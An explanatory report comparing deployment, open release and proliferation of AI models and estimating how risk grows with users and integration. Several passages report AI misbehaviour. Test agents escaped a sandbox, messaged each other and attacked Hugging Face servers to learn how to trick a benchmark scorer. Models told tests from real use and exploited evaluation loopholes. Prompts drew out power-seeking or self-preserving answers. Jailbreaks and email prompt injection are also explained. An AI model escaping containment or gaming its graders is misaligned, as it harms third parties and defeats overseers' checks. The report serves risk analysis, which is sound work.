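# How the Spread of an AI System Affects Its Risk: Deployment, Open Release and Proliferation Compared

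## Three ways an AI system spreads

An AI model can reach people by three routes. Its developer can run it on its own computers and let others use it over the internet (deployment). The developer can publish the model so that anyone can download it (open release). Or the model, or the abilities that make it valuable, can end up with people the developer never chose (proliferation). The route determines who uses the model, what they use it for, and who can step in when something goes wrong. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, points out that a change in a model's surroundings can change its risk considerably while its abilities stay the same.

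### Weights, and what it takes to run them

A language model turns an input, such as a question, into an output by calculating with a very large set of numbers called weights. The model learns these weights from many examples during training. The weights encode what the model has learned, according to a 2024 report on open models by the US telecommunications agency NTIA. A finished product has other parts, such as an interface, filters and perhaps a web search tool, but anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model.

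A model's weights are stored as files. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights. A copy on Hugging Face, a site where people share models, takes up 1.56 terabytes in 118 files and fits on an ordinary external hard drive. Most of that space is taken up by the parameters themselves, which need about 1.4 terabytes at four bits each, before any overhead, according to the cloud company Hyperstack.

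Running Kimi K3 is harder, because the weights have to fit into the memory of graphics processors (GPUs). An Nvidia H200, a common data-centre GPU, has 141 gigabytes, so a server with eight of them has 1,128, which is too little for Kimi K3. One user reported on Moonshot AI's page for the model needing two such servers, which took 13 minutes to start and then ran a single request at about 17 tokens (word fragments) per second. With Nvidia's newer B300 GPUs, the intended minimum is one server of eight.

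Buying sixteen H200s would cost roughly half a million dollars, not counting the servers around them, based on the price of about $32,000 each given in *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025). Spheron, a company that rents out GPUs, listed a server with eight H200s at $38.96 an hour on 27 November 2026, so renting two servers would cost about $78 an hour. One server is enough to run GLM-5.3, Z.AI's model of August 2026, whose weights need about 743 gigabytes. Smaller models need far less memory. The files in the *K2-Horizon* (2026) family range from 758 gigabytes for the largest model to 2.2 for the smallest, which a laptop can handle. The cost of hardware therefore stops most individuals from running the largest models at home, but it probably doesn't stop a company, a university or a reasonably funded criminal group from renting enough to run one for an afternoon.

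### Using a service versus holding a copy

Most people who use AI never handle the model's weights. They type into an app, or their software sends requests through a programming interface (API), and someone else's computers run the model. Whoever hosts the model therefore has considerable control over its use. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a developer who hosts a model can do: monitor usage, limit the rate of requests, detect odd activity, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. Safeguards are measures against misuse, such as trained refusals, filters on requests, monitoring and account bans.

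Once somebody downloads the weights, the developer loses all of these powers over that copy, though it keeps them over any version it hosts itself. The person with the copy can fine-tune the model, or train it further to change its behavior, whether to support a neglected language or to remove its refusals. They can also use it without sending data to anyone, which NTIA notes can matter in healthcare and finance. The same privacy that protects a hospital's patient records unavoidably hides misuse as well.

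Hosting also has limits. A provider sees customers' requests but, as Tse and colleagues acknowledge, sees little of what customers do with the answers. Some providers let customers fine-tune a closed model through the API, which can override the model's safeguards even when the customer means no harm.

Discussions of "open" and "closed" models tend to skip a middle case, in which customers use an open model as a hosted service. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, found seven providers already offering Kimi-K3 on the marketplace OpenRouter when its weights came out. The provider that customers choose can monitor them and cut them off, but a banned customer can try another provider.

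### Deployment, open release and proliferation

Deployment broadly means putting a model to use. Here it means more narrowly that the developer offers the model as a service and keeps the weights. A model whose weights stay with the developer is called a closed model, and Claude and GPT are familiar examples.

In an open release, the developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download, making it an open-weight model. People often call such models "open source", but Lambert's lecture *Open Language Models* (2026) reserves that term for releases that also include training data and code, and excludes models under custom licences with added conditions. By that standard, DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM are open-weight rather than open-source families. The *K2-Horizon* developers also published their training data (21.6 terabytes), their code and 380 snapshots of the models at different points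 in training.

Deployment and open release are both decisions made by the developer. Proliferation, the spread of a capability to parties its first developer did not choose, can happen without a decision or against one. In 2022 Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model first and publish the weights later. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) recounts that the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted version opened. Similarly, in 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the weights were soon circulating online.

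Both cases were leaks. Theft is harder to document, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 experts, identified no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025. Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, can transfer some of a model's abilities without anyone taking its weights. A competitor may also develop the same ability independently. Even if the developer of a closed model keeps its weights secure, an open-weight model may match its abilities some months later. People in the field call this delay the capability gap. It matters to any decision to publish a model because the relevant risk is the marginal risk, which is the risk the release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible.

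The table compares the routes on four practical points.

| | Deployment as a service | Open release | Proliferation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can use the model? | Anyone the developer admits, on its terms | Anyone with the weights and the hardware, and the customers of anyone who hosts it | Whoever obtained a copy or built an equivalent, and whoever they share it with |
| Who can see how people use it? | The developer, as far as requests reveal it | Each host, for its own copy | The new holder; the developer may not know that one exists |
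| Who can fix a flaw? | The developer, for all users at once | The developer can publish a new version; each holder decides whether to install it | The new holder |
| Who can withdraw it? | The developer | Nobody completely; sharing sites can remove their copies | Nobody the developer can instruct |

In practice, a single model can fall under all three columns. Its developer can sell access to it and publish its weights, and a third party can then fine-tune a copy and pass it on under another name.

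### Four quantities behind "widely distributed"

Distribution is how far an AI system has spread. People measure it in at least four ways and don't always notice which one they are using. The first is the number of users. The second is integration, which is how far the model is built into other software and institutions, including the tools and permissions it has. The third is the number of independent holders, the parties who have the weights and can run them without asking anyone. A cloud company that serves a closed model under contract isn't an independent holder, because the contract can end. The fourth is how much control the developer retains.

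ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users and one independent holder, OpenAI, which can change the model for all of them overnight. An open model with a few thousand downloads may have fewer regular users than a mid-sized company's internal chatbot, but it has up to a few thousand holders, and its developer can't make any of them update. Many published models are like this. In a comment that NTIA quotes, GitHub observed that "the default state is obscurity" for anything posted publicly online. Most of the 380 K2-Horizon snapshots will probably never interest anyone outside research.

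Integration can be high even when a system has few users. Suppose a bank connects a closed model to its payment system and lets it move money, with six employees supervising. An error there could do more damage than a million idle chats would. The reverse is also common, as when a chat window has an enormous audience but can only produce text.

The release of GLM-5.3 shows that the number of possible holders of a model can jump without a similar rise in users. Tse and colleagues describe how Z.AI first gave vetted security partners access in controlled settings, then opened the model more broadly and through an API, and published the weights last. (The first step is an example of trusted access, in which vetted users get abilities that the general public doesn't.) When the weights went online on 28 August 2026, the number of people using GLM-5.3 probably changed little that day, but the set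 of possible holders grew from a handful of organisations at most to anyone with enough disk space.

Even after an open release, a developer can keep a little control through the licence. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires a separate agreement from businesses that sell access to models and take in more than $20 million over twelve months, and Lambert notes that the GLM-5.3 licence requires a security review from companies above $10 billion. He adds that courts have not tested many of these terms and that the branding rules in such licences have largely not taken hold. Such terms may restrain a large company with a legal department, but they will do very little to stop an anonymous user. A model's size helps with control somewhat more than its licence does, because large and heavily used models tend to run in commercial data centres, where NTIA expects legal takedown requests to have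 a better chance than against small models on private machines.

The four can vary independently, but they are related. Publishing weights tends to bring in competing hosts, and cheaper or more convenient access brings in users and integrations. Because this takes time, the first week's download count alone may be the wrong measure for a decision-maker to use.

### From fully closed to fully open

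The choice between keeping a model and publishing it has many intermediate options. Solaiman set them out in 2023 as a gradient with six levels:

1. Fully closed: nobody outside the developer can use the system. Google's image generator Imagen was an example.
2. Gradual or staged release: access widens in steps. OpenAI published its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months in 2019.
3. Hosted access: people use the model through an interface, as with Midjourney or ChatGPT.
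4. Cloud or API access: other software can send requests, as with GPT-3.
5. Downloadable: the weights are available, but some components, such as the training data, are not.
6. Fully open: everything is available, as with EleutherAI's GPT-J.

She argued that each step towards openness makes outside audits and research easier but makes risks harder to control, while each step back concentrates power in the companies that hold the models. Staged release has no fixed place on the list because it moves a model through the other levels over time. GPT-2, for example, ended up downloadable.

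The version in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* drops the staged level and has seven levels. It separates APIs that only answer requests from those that also allow fine-tuning, and full openness with licence restrictions from full openness without them. Solaiman had counted BLOOM, a multilingual model by the research community BigScience, as fully open, but the newer list places it one step lower because its licence restricts use. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) places the critical point in this range where weights become public. A developer can release closed weights later, but it can't undo a release because it can't recall copies that others already hold.

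Some of what Solaiman described in 2023 no longer holds. Language models with fewer than six billion parameters tended to be open then, while more powerful ones, especially from large companies, tended to be closed. Anyone may now download Kimi K3, which is more than 400 times the size of a six-billion-parameter model.

Anyone may download it, but few can run it, and the gradient doesn't capture this difference. Two years later, Solaiman returned to the problem with a larger group in *Beyond Release*, which separates availability (whether the developer has released a component) from access (whether a given person can use it) and divides access into three parts.

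Resourcing covers hardware and money. In early 2025, running Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B at its original precision and full context length took twelve H100 GPUs, which cost around $300,000. GPT-4 was closed, but anyone could send it a million tokens of input for $10, so it was more accessible to a person with only a laptop.

Technical usability covers the skills and software a person needs to use a model. A good interface opens a model to non-programmers, including those who mean harm. Solaiman and colleagues give the example of deepfake apps built on image generators, which people have used to make intimate images of others without consent, including of minors. Utility is how well the model does what the person wants. Meta's documentation for Llama 3.1 listed eight languages, while DeepSeek's documentation for V3 listed dozens, including Amharic, so the two open models were not equally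 useful to an Amharic speaker.

The framework works better as a checklist than as a measure, because it offers no way to combine its variables into a score and its hardware prices will date quickly. The resourcing barrier is also weaker than it looks to a single user, because one well-funded holder can run a large model and sell access to everyone else, as those seven providers did with Kimi K3. Still, the framework explains why a release decision alone is a poor guide to how many people will use a model. Solaiman and colleagues argue that as access grows, more people can benefit from the system and more might misuse it, while the host has more traffic to watch, in more languages.

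## Estimating how risk changes with the number of users

More users mean more accidents and more misuse, but how many more depends on the kind of harm. For a small harm such as bad tax advice from a chatbot, doubling the audience roughly doubles the number of people who follow the advice. For a catastrophe, such as someone using a model to help build a biological weapon, people usually want to know how likely it is to happen at all, and that chance can't keep doubling because it can't exceed 100%.

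### Everyday harms and rare catastrophes

Suppose that every user has the same small chance, p, of causing a catastrophe with the model in a given year, and that users act independently of each other. The chance that a particular user doesn't cause one is 1 − p. The chance that none of N users does is 1 − p multiplied by itself N times. So the chance of at least one catastrophe is:

1 − (1 − p)^N

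The expected number of catastrophes a year is p × N, where p is the yearly probability of a catastrophe per user and N is the number of users. Nobody has measured p, but suppose it is one in ten million, which makes the arithmetic easy. With a million users, the expected number is 0.1 a year and the chance of at least one is about 10%. With 100 million users, the expected number is 10 a year and at least one catastrophe is nearly certain.

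As long as the expected number of catastrophes is well below one, the chance of at least one rises nearly in proportion to it. Doubling the number of users from one million to two million raises that chance from 9.5% to about 18%. Doubling it from 100 million to 200 million hardly changes the chance, which is already above 99.99%, but raises the expected number from 10 to 20.

If the first catastrophe would be so bad that later ones hardly matter, the right measure is the chance of at least one. For most misuse, such as attacks on hospital computers, a second incident is about as bad as the first, so the expected number of incidents is a better measure. A developer with 100 million users who looked only at the chance of at least one incident could conclude that another 100 million users would add no risk, because that chance was already close to 100%.

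Both assumptions behind the formula are doubtful. The chance p isn't the same for every user, because people differ enormously in what they want to do and what they are able to do. If each user has their own chance of causing a catastrophe, the formula has to multiply together every user's chance of not causing one. As long as each user's chance of causing one is small, the result depends almost entirely on the sum of those chances. If a thousand people each have a one-in-a-thousand chance and everyone else has none, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 63%. If all thousand are among the first million users, the next 99 million add no risk. If the developer keeps the thousand out, it can serve 100 million people without this risk.

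Users are also not independent of one another. Someone who finds a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's refusals) may post it online, which raises every user's chance of causing harm. A bad update reaches all users of a hosted model together, as with the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI rolled back in 2025, and connected systems can share a failure. Dependence can also lower the risk, because after a first serious case, a developer that hosts the model can ban accounts and tighten its filters, so later users are less likely to repeat it.

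A less obvious kind of dependence comes from not knowing p. Before release, it may be unclear whether a model would help a weapon-maker at all. Suppose there is a 50% chance that it's useless for this, so that p is zero, and a 50% chance that p is two in ten million. The average is still one in ten million, but the results differ:

| Users | Expected catastrophes per year | Chance of at least one, if p is known | Chance of at least one, if p is either zero or double |
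|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.1 | 9.5% | 9.1% |
| 10 million | 1 | 63% | 43% |
| 100 million | 10 | over 99.99% | 50% |
| 1 billion | 100 | over 99.99% | 50% |

At a million users, the uncertainty makes little difference. At 100 million, the chance levels off at 50%, because the remaining uncertainty is about the model rather than how many people have it. At that scale, finding out which case is true is probably more useful than slightly reducing the number of users.

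### Why testing misses rare failures

Testing works badly for estimating the rate of rare failures. Suppose a developer tries 10,000 prompts and sees no failures. The true failure rate could still be 3 in 10,000, because a model with that rate would pass such a test about 5% of the time. (By what statisticians call the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on the rate after n trials without a failure is about 3/n.) At 100 million requests a day, a rate of 3 in 10,000 would produce 30,000 failures a day. That figure is an upper limit at 95% confidence, and the real number may be zero. To lower the limit to one failure a day, the developer would need 300 million trials without a failure.

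Real tests are often smaller than 10,000 prompts. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. Larger tests would not fully solve the problem, because a model may behave differently when it detects a test. The rule of three would then give an upper limit on the rate of the behavior during tests, which may differ from the rate in real use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations.

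### Forecasting from a small test

Jones and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, found a way to get more information from a small test. A record of 1,000 refusals reveals little by itself. But a model's answers to the same prompt vary, and a prompt that it refuses 999 times in 1,000 still produces the unwanted behaviour once. The researchers call the chance that a prompt produces that behaviour its elicitation probability. This chance varies a lot between prompts, and much of the risk comes from the few prompts where it is highest.

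Their method has four steps:

1. Collect test prompts, perhaps 1,000, of the same kind as the ones users will send.
2. Estimate each prompt's elicitation probability, either by sampling many answers or by calculating how likely the model is to produce one particular harmful answer.
3. Take the ten highest values and work out how quickly they rise towards the top, for example from the worst prompt in 100 to the worst in 1,000.
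4. Extend that trend to the worst prompt in 100,000, or however many the deployment will involve.

Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n reaches. The extension relies on the fact that, when n is large, plotting −log(−log Q(n)) against log n gives roughly a straight line. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with things like the highest flood in a century, gives some reason to expect this.

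Suppose the worst prompt in 100 works once in a million tries (10^−6) and the worst in 1,000 works once in 10,000 tries (10^−4). The size of the exponent has fallen from 6 to 4. On a straight line, each further tenfold increase in prompts again reduces it to two thirds of its previous value, giving 2.67 for 10,000 prompts and 1.78 for 100,000. The worst prompt in 100,000 should therefore work about once in 60 tries, even though a developer who sent each of the 1,000 test prompts once would almost certainly have seen only refusals.

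To test the forecasts, the researchers had a model write 100,000 prompts asking for instructions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast how dangerous the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts would be, then compared the forecasts with the actual results. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, rising to 86% for misuse forecasts that went from 900 prompts to 90,000. A forecast that is too low gives a developer false confidence. This method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

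The forecasts' average error in these tests was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some errors must have been far larger than a factor of ten. Many of these large errors were probably in tiny probabilities, since the average error in the probabilities themselves was below 0.02.

Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance that at least one of up to 500,000 prompts would succeed if each were tried once. This calculation multiplies unequal chances, as in the thousand-people example. Their forecasts from 1,000 prompts were off by a factor of about 20 on average, compared with about 300 for the bell-curve method. The combined chance could be high even when no single prompt worked reliably, so an attacker with enough tries doesn't need a good jailbreak.

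The method also worked on behaviour that involves no malicious user. The researchers generated 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that turn a model into, say, a sales or medical assistant, and looked for ones that made it choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. Forecasts for the worst system prompt were off by an average of 0.05 on a scale from zero to one. The researchers acknowledge that a model's answers to multiple-choice questions may be a poor guide to what it does on a real task.

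The longest extrapolation tested covered three orders of magnitude, but going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion requests requires six. The test prompts and the "deployment" prompts also came from the same source, whereas real attackers change their approach when something fails and ordinary users find new uses for a model. The method therefore suits a developer who wants to know what would happen with many more users like the current ones, for instance after a small beta test, but it is much less useful if the new users will be different.

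The researchers suggest running the forecast continuously on live traffic, which would keep the sample up to date. But a developer could do this only for traffic it hosts itself.

### Signs of distress among ChatGPT's users

Published rates from real use are scarce, but OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives some for mental health. The company estimated what share of ChatGPT's users show certain warning signs in a given week. TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025) put the service's audience at more than 800 million weekly users, which turns the shares into numbers of people:

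| Warning sign | Share of weekly users | People per week, at 800 million users |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

One person can show several signs, so adding up the rows would overstate the total. OpenAI says that small differences in measuring such rare events can change the estimates a lot, and that its detection has to tolerate some false positives. Of 10,000 users, 0.07% is seven people. A detector that found all seven but wrongly flagged 1% of the other users would flag about 100 people by mistake.

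These figures describe who is using ChatGPT, not whether ChatGPT made anyone ill. Any group of 800 million people includes many with suicidal thoughts, and some of them will mention it to a chatbot. To estimate the harm, one would have to multiply the number of users by the share in distress, the share of those who get a bad response, and the share of those for whom the bad response makes things worse, and then subtract the number of people the model helped, perhaps by pointing them to a crisis line.

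OpenAI has published the second factor and some information about the third. It estimated that an update to its GPT-5 model cut the responses that fell short of its own standards by 65% in conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by about 80% where users showed signs of emotional reliance. In more than 1,000 deliberately difficult test conversations about self-harm and suicide, the new version met the standards 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the previous one. OpenAI warns that error rates on such tests don't represent average traffic, so it would be wrong to multiply 1.2 million people by the new version's 9% failure rate.

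If 1% of the people in the suicide row got a bad response, that would be 12,000 people a week. The 1% is an assumption, because OpenAI reported how much bad responses fell but not the rate they fell from. The company also wrote the standards, measured the results and has a commercial interest in good results. The outside clinicians it brought in to rate the answers agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time, so even experts often differ on what counts as a bad response.

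Because the estimate multiplies the number of users by the rate of bad responses, cutting that rate by 65% prevents as many bad responses as cutting the number of users by 65%, and nobody loses access. A very large audience is therefore less alarming as long as somebody can still correct the system.

### User numbers in EU law

Lawmakers have fewer measurements than OpenAI does, and the European Union uses the size of a model's audience as one sign of risk. Its AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". According to one of the Act's recitals (explanatory paragraphs at the start of a law), this risk increases "with model capabilities and model reach" (quoted in Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025, *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*).

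Under the criteria in Annex XIII of the EU AI Act, the European Commission must consider whether a model has a high impact on the EU market because of its reach, and must presume that it does once the model has been available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The number of registered end users is a separate criterion. Passing 10,000 business users is not decisive on its own, because Recital 111 calls for an overall assessment that also covers things like the model's autonomy and the tools it has access to.

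Röttger and colleagues, who wrote their study for the Commission's research centre, think such a count would mainly pick up the risk from bias. A chatbot that leans slightly to one side on a political question has a negligible effect in any one conversation. But if it changes the vote of one user in a thousand, that is ten votes with 10,000 users and 40,000 votes with 40 million, enough to decide a close election. This kind of harm depends on scale and doesn't require an advanced model or bad intentions. The researchers consider such harms almost certain to be happening already, but they don't think that reach alone could plausibly cause a catastrophe.

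A threshold on user numbers is poorly suited to catastrophic misuse. With the one-in-ten-million figure from above, 10,000 users would bring a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe in a year, but nothing special happens at that number. Business users are also an odd unit, because a two-person bakery and a national bank each count once. A company whose app runs on the model and serves 50 million people also counts once, unless the count includes the app's users.

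Röttger and colleagues therefore want every company that offers a model to many people, through an app or an API, to report its monthly users to the authority, which would add up the numbers. The requirement would cover third parties that host open-weight models but not people who run a model on their own machines, whom the researchers expect to be too few to matter for the total. They reject download counts, likes on Hugging Face and press coverage as substitutes because these reflect popularity rather than monthly use.

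That seems right for political bias, where a few thousand private users make no difference, but for a weapon the private users may matter most, since no provider can see what they are doing.

Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, relies on user numbers more directly. It places stricter rules on online services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. ChatGPT became the first AI chatbot to fall under these rules in August 2026, according to *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules* (Schumacher, 2026). It was already well above the threshold, with a reported 159 million monthly users for the six months to March, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*. The duties concern risks such as the spread of illegal content, which do grow with the audience. With the same invented p, a service with 45 million users would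 already have a 99% chance of at least one catastrophe a year, so a regulator worried about catastrophes would have to act much earlier and on other grounds.

### What a user count leaves out

As the example of the thousand dangerous people suggests, who the users are can matter more than how many there are. A vetted group of 500 virologists might be more or less worrying than a million schoolchildren, depending on how good the vetting is. The audience for a model's output matters too. Solaiman and colleagues observe that the impact of AI-generated disinformation is limited by how widely it is distributed, so one user with a large following can do more damage than thousands of users with almost no readers. Röttger and colleagues exclude people who only read a model's output from their definition of reach, because otherwise nearly everyone on the internet would count as a user of the major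 models.

The mix of users also changes as a model spreads. Bengio and colleagues estimate that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, with more than half the population using AI in some countries and probably less than 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. The next few hundred million users will therefore often speak different languages and want different things from current users. A developer that multiplies the current failure rate by the expected number of users may greatly overestimate or underestimate future failures.

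Benefits grow with use as well. If each additional user brings the same expected benefit and the same expected harm, doubling the audience doubles both, and a release that was worthwhile for a million people is worthwhile for 100 million. Under that assumption, the number of users affects how much is at stake but not whether to go ahead. A larger audience becomes a reason for restriction when later users are riskier than earlier ones, harm grows faster than use, or the developer can't keep up with the traffic. Tighter filters can also drive users away by wrongly blocking requests, as Solaiman and colleagues note.

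A model can do harm even with no public users. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models on a benchmark called ExploitGym. The models ran as agents, working through long tasks on their own with software tools, in isolated virtual computers without direct internet access. OpenAI ran them without the safeguards used in its public products to measure the most they could do.

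According to OpenAI (2026), the isolation failed when the agents reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in the software that supplied them with program packages. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents used the same software to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face. They seemed mainly to want to find out how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into passing them on tasks they couldn't solve. OpenAI, which called the incident a "warning shot", adds in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

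The main model behind the attack was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, attributes only about 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model he names. He took part in METR's investigation, which was limited because it covered mostly one week in July and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators also had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. But METR and OpenAI agree on the main facts.

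The prototype had one holder and no customers, so by the usual count its distribution was close to zero. Yet METR reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents across the models it was testing, and each of those runs was another chance for something to go wrong. The runs weren't independent, since a trick that one agent discovered was soon available to hundreds of others. A developer that keeps a model to itself therefore still needs to estimate N, counting runs instead of users, and to know what each run can connect to.

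## Estimating how risk changes with integration into other systems

The attack on Hugging Face required agents that could reach other people's computers, but it did not require any customers. Integration affects risk in three ways. Tools and permissions can turn a model's wrong answer into a wrong action. Organisations that rely on the same model can fail at the same time. And the more work people build around a model, the harder it is to withdraw, even if it turns out to be flawed.

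### From a wrong answer to a wrong action

Suppose a German company buys 1,000 litres of fuel and the invoice gives the price per litre as "€1,250". German uses a comma where English uses a decimal point, so the price is €1.25. A model that reads the comma as a thousands separator will calculate a bill of €1.25 million instead of €1,250.

If a chatbot gets the total wrong, the employee who asked will almost certainly notice, and nothing happens until someone acts on the answer. If a coding agent makes the same mistake while writing the company's invoice software, the program will misread every such invoice. Tests or a reviewer may catch the error, and programmers can restore the previous version of the code, but that won't correct the invoices already processed. If the model can make payments, it may send €1.25 million to the fuel supplier, and the company then has to rely on the supplier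 to return it.

The expected yearly cost is the number of errors, multiplied by the share that nobody catches in time, multiplied by the average cost of each uncaught error. With invented numbers, the same model making the same 100 errors a year gives very different results:

| Use | Share not caught in time | Cost of each uncaught error | Expected yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 5% | €100 | €500 |
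| Coding agent, with review | 10% | €5,000 | €50,000 |
| Payments, no approval needed | 100% | €20,000 | €2 million |
| Payments, a person approves each one | 5% | €20,000 | €100,000 |

Adding a person to approve payments cuts the cost as much as making the model 20 times more accurate would. The 5% may be optimistic, because someone who has approved hundreds of correct payments in a row may stop reading them.

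The worst case depends more on the model's permissions than on its task. An agent whose job is to pay bills of about €1,000 can still send €1.25 million if its access to the account has no limit. Permissions that look harmless separately can also be dangerous together. If an agent can read incoming email, open confidential files and send messages, an outsider can email it instructions to forward the files, and the model may follow them as if they came from its owner (known as prompt injection). Removing any one of the three permissions blocks this particular attack. Some connections are easy to overlook, such as the package software through which OpenAI's agents reached the internet in July.

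Errors have more chances to spread in long tasks because each step builds on earlier ones. If an agent has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each step and can't recover from mistakes, a 50-step task goes wrong about 39% of the time. Bengio and colleagues noted in February 2026 that leading systems still struggled to recover from basic errors in longer workflows. Models have improved since then, but people also give them longer tasks.

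### One hundred organisations, one model

Now suppose that 100 organisations each have a 1% chance of a serious AI failure in a given year. The expected number of failures is one a year, whether they use 100 unrelated models or all share a single one. But the failures are distributed very differently:

| | 100 unrelated models | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures per year | 1 | 1 |
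| Chance of at least one failure | 63% | 1% |
| Chance of more than five failures | 0.05% | 1% |
| Chance that all 100 fail | practically zero (10^−200) | 1% |

The right-hand column assumes that a failure of the shared model affects everyone who uses it. Most years then have no failures, and about once a century all 100 organisations fail together. Each organisation's risk is 1% in both columns, so none has much reason to avoid the popular model. The extra risk falls on people who need at least some of the organisations to keep working.

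If the organisations are hospitals, one that loses its systems can send patients to its neighbours, unless they have lost theirs too. A simple way to represent this is to assume that harm grows with the square of the number of failures in a year, so two failures are four times as bad as one. The expected harm is then about 2 units a year if the hospitals use unrelated models and 100 units if they share one (a 1% chance of 100² = 10,000 units).

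Organisations usually share only some sources of risk. If only a tenth of each organisation's risk came from the shared model, and the rest from its own staff and software, the chance of all 100 failing together would still be about 0.1%.

Ordinary software has already failed in this way. In July 2024 a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed Windows computers at airlines, hospitals and banks in many countries on the same day. A bad update to a hosted AI model might be harder to notice than a crash, because a model that has become slightly worse at assessing loan applications still produces plausible answers.

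Open release removes part of this danger, because organisations that run their own copies of a model don't all receive an update or lose service at the same time. But the copies have the same weights, so an input that makes one fail will probably make the others fail, and nobody can fix them all at once.

### Evidence on shared errors

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) uses a mathematical model of hiring to show that a shared algorithm can do harm even when nothing malfunctions. ("Monoculture" is a farming term for growing a single crop variety, which can let one disease destroy a region's crops.) In the model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own human evaluator or a vendor's algorithm, which is more accurate. Evaluators at different firms make independent mistakes, while firms that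 use the algorithm get the same ranking. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

If both firms use the algorithm, the one that chooses second gets the algorithm's second choice, with no independent evaluation to correct a mistake in the ranking. The algorithm's greater accuracy can make up for this. If it does so exactly, a firm whose competitor uses the algorithm would do equally well with the algorithm or its own human evaluator. But the firm would still be worse off than if both had used human evaluators, because a more accurate competitor that chooses first tends to leave weaker candidates.

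If an algorithm is slightly more accurate than people, each firm does better by adopting it, whatever the other does. But when both do, their two hires together are worse than if both had relied on people. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under two fairly natural conditions, such an algorithm exists for any level of human accuracy. The proof doesn't show how often this happens in real markets. The problem disappears if the algorithm is good enough, since a perfect ranking would give the firms the two best candidates.

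In hiring, the worry is that every employer will reject the same applicants. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, proposed measuring this by dividing the share of people rejected everywhere by the share expected if the decisions were independent. If three employers each reject 20% of applicants, independent decisions would lead to 0.8% being rejected by all three (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If the actual share is 4%, the ratio is 5.

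The researchers tested whether sharing components raises this ratio, counting a model's errors as the failures. Sharing training data reliably raised it on three datasets. Sharing a foundation model, a general model that developers adapt to particular tasks, gave mixed results. The ratio was consistently higher when developers left the foundation model unchanged and trained only a simple layer on top than when they fine-tuned it. Two companies that build on the same model will therefore not necessarily fail the same people, and how much their failures overlap depends partly on how they adapt the model.

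Using different models may help less than one would expect. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. They counted only questions that both models in a pair got wrong, since two good models will agree on many right answers. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the other, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance.

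Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did models that were more accurate, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between them. Some of the agreement may arise because certain wrong answers are more tempting than others. The models are also old now. Still, Kim and colleagues cite separate work by Goel and colleagues that used a different measure and also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

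The researchers then had 20 models rate 60 résumés for 30 jobs and simulated firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose independently at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got no interview. If every firm had used the same model for the same job, the figure would have been 75%, because all of them would have interviewed the same quarter. Some of the excluded applicants may have been unsuitable for the job.

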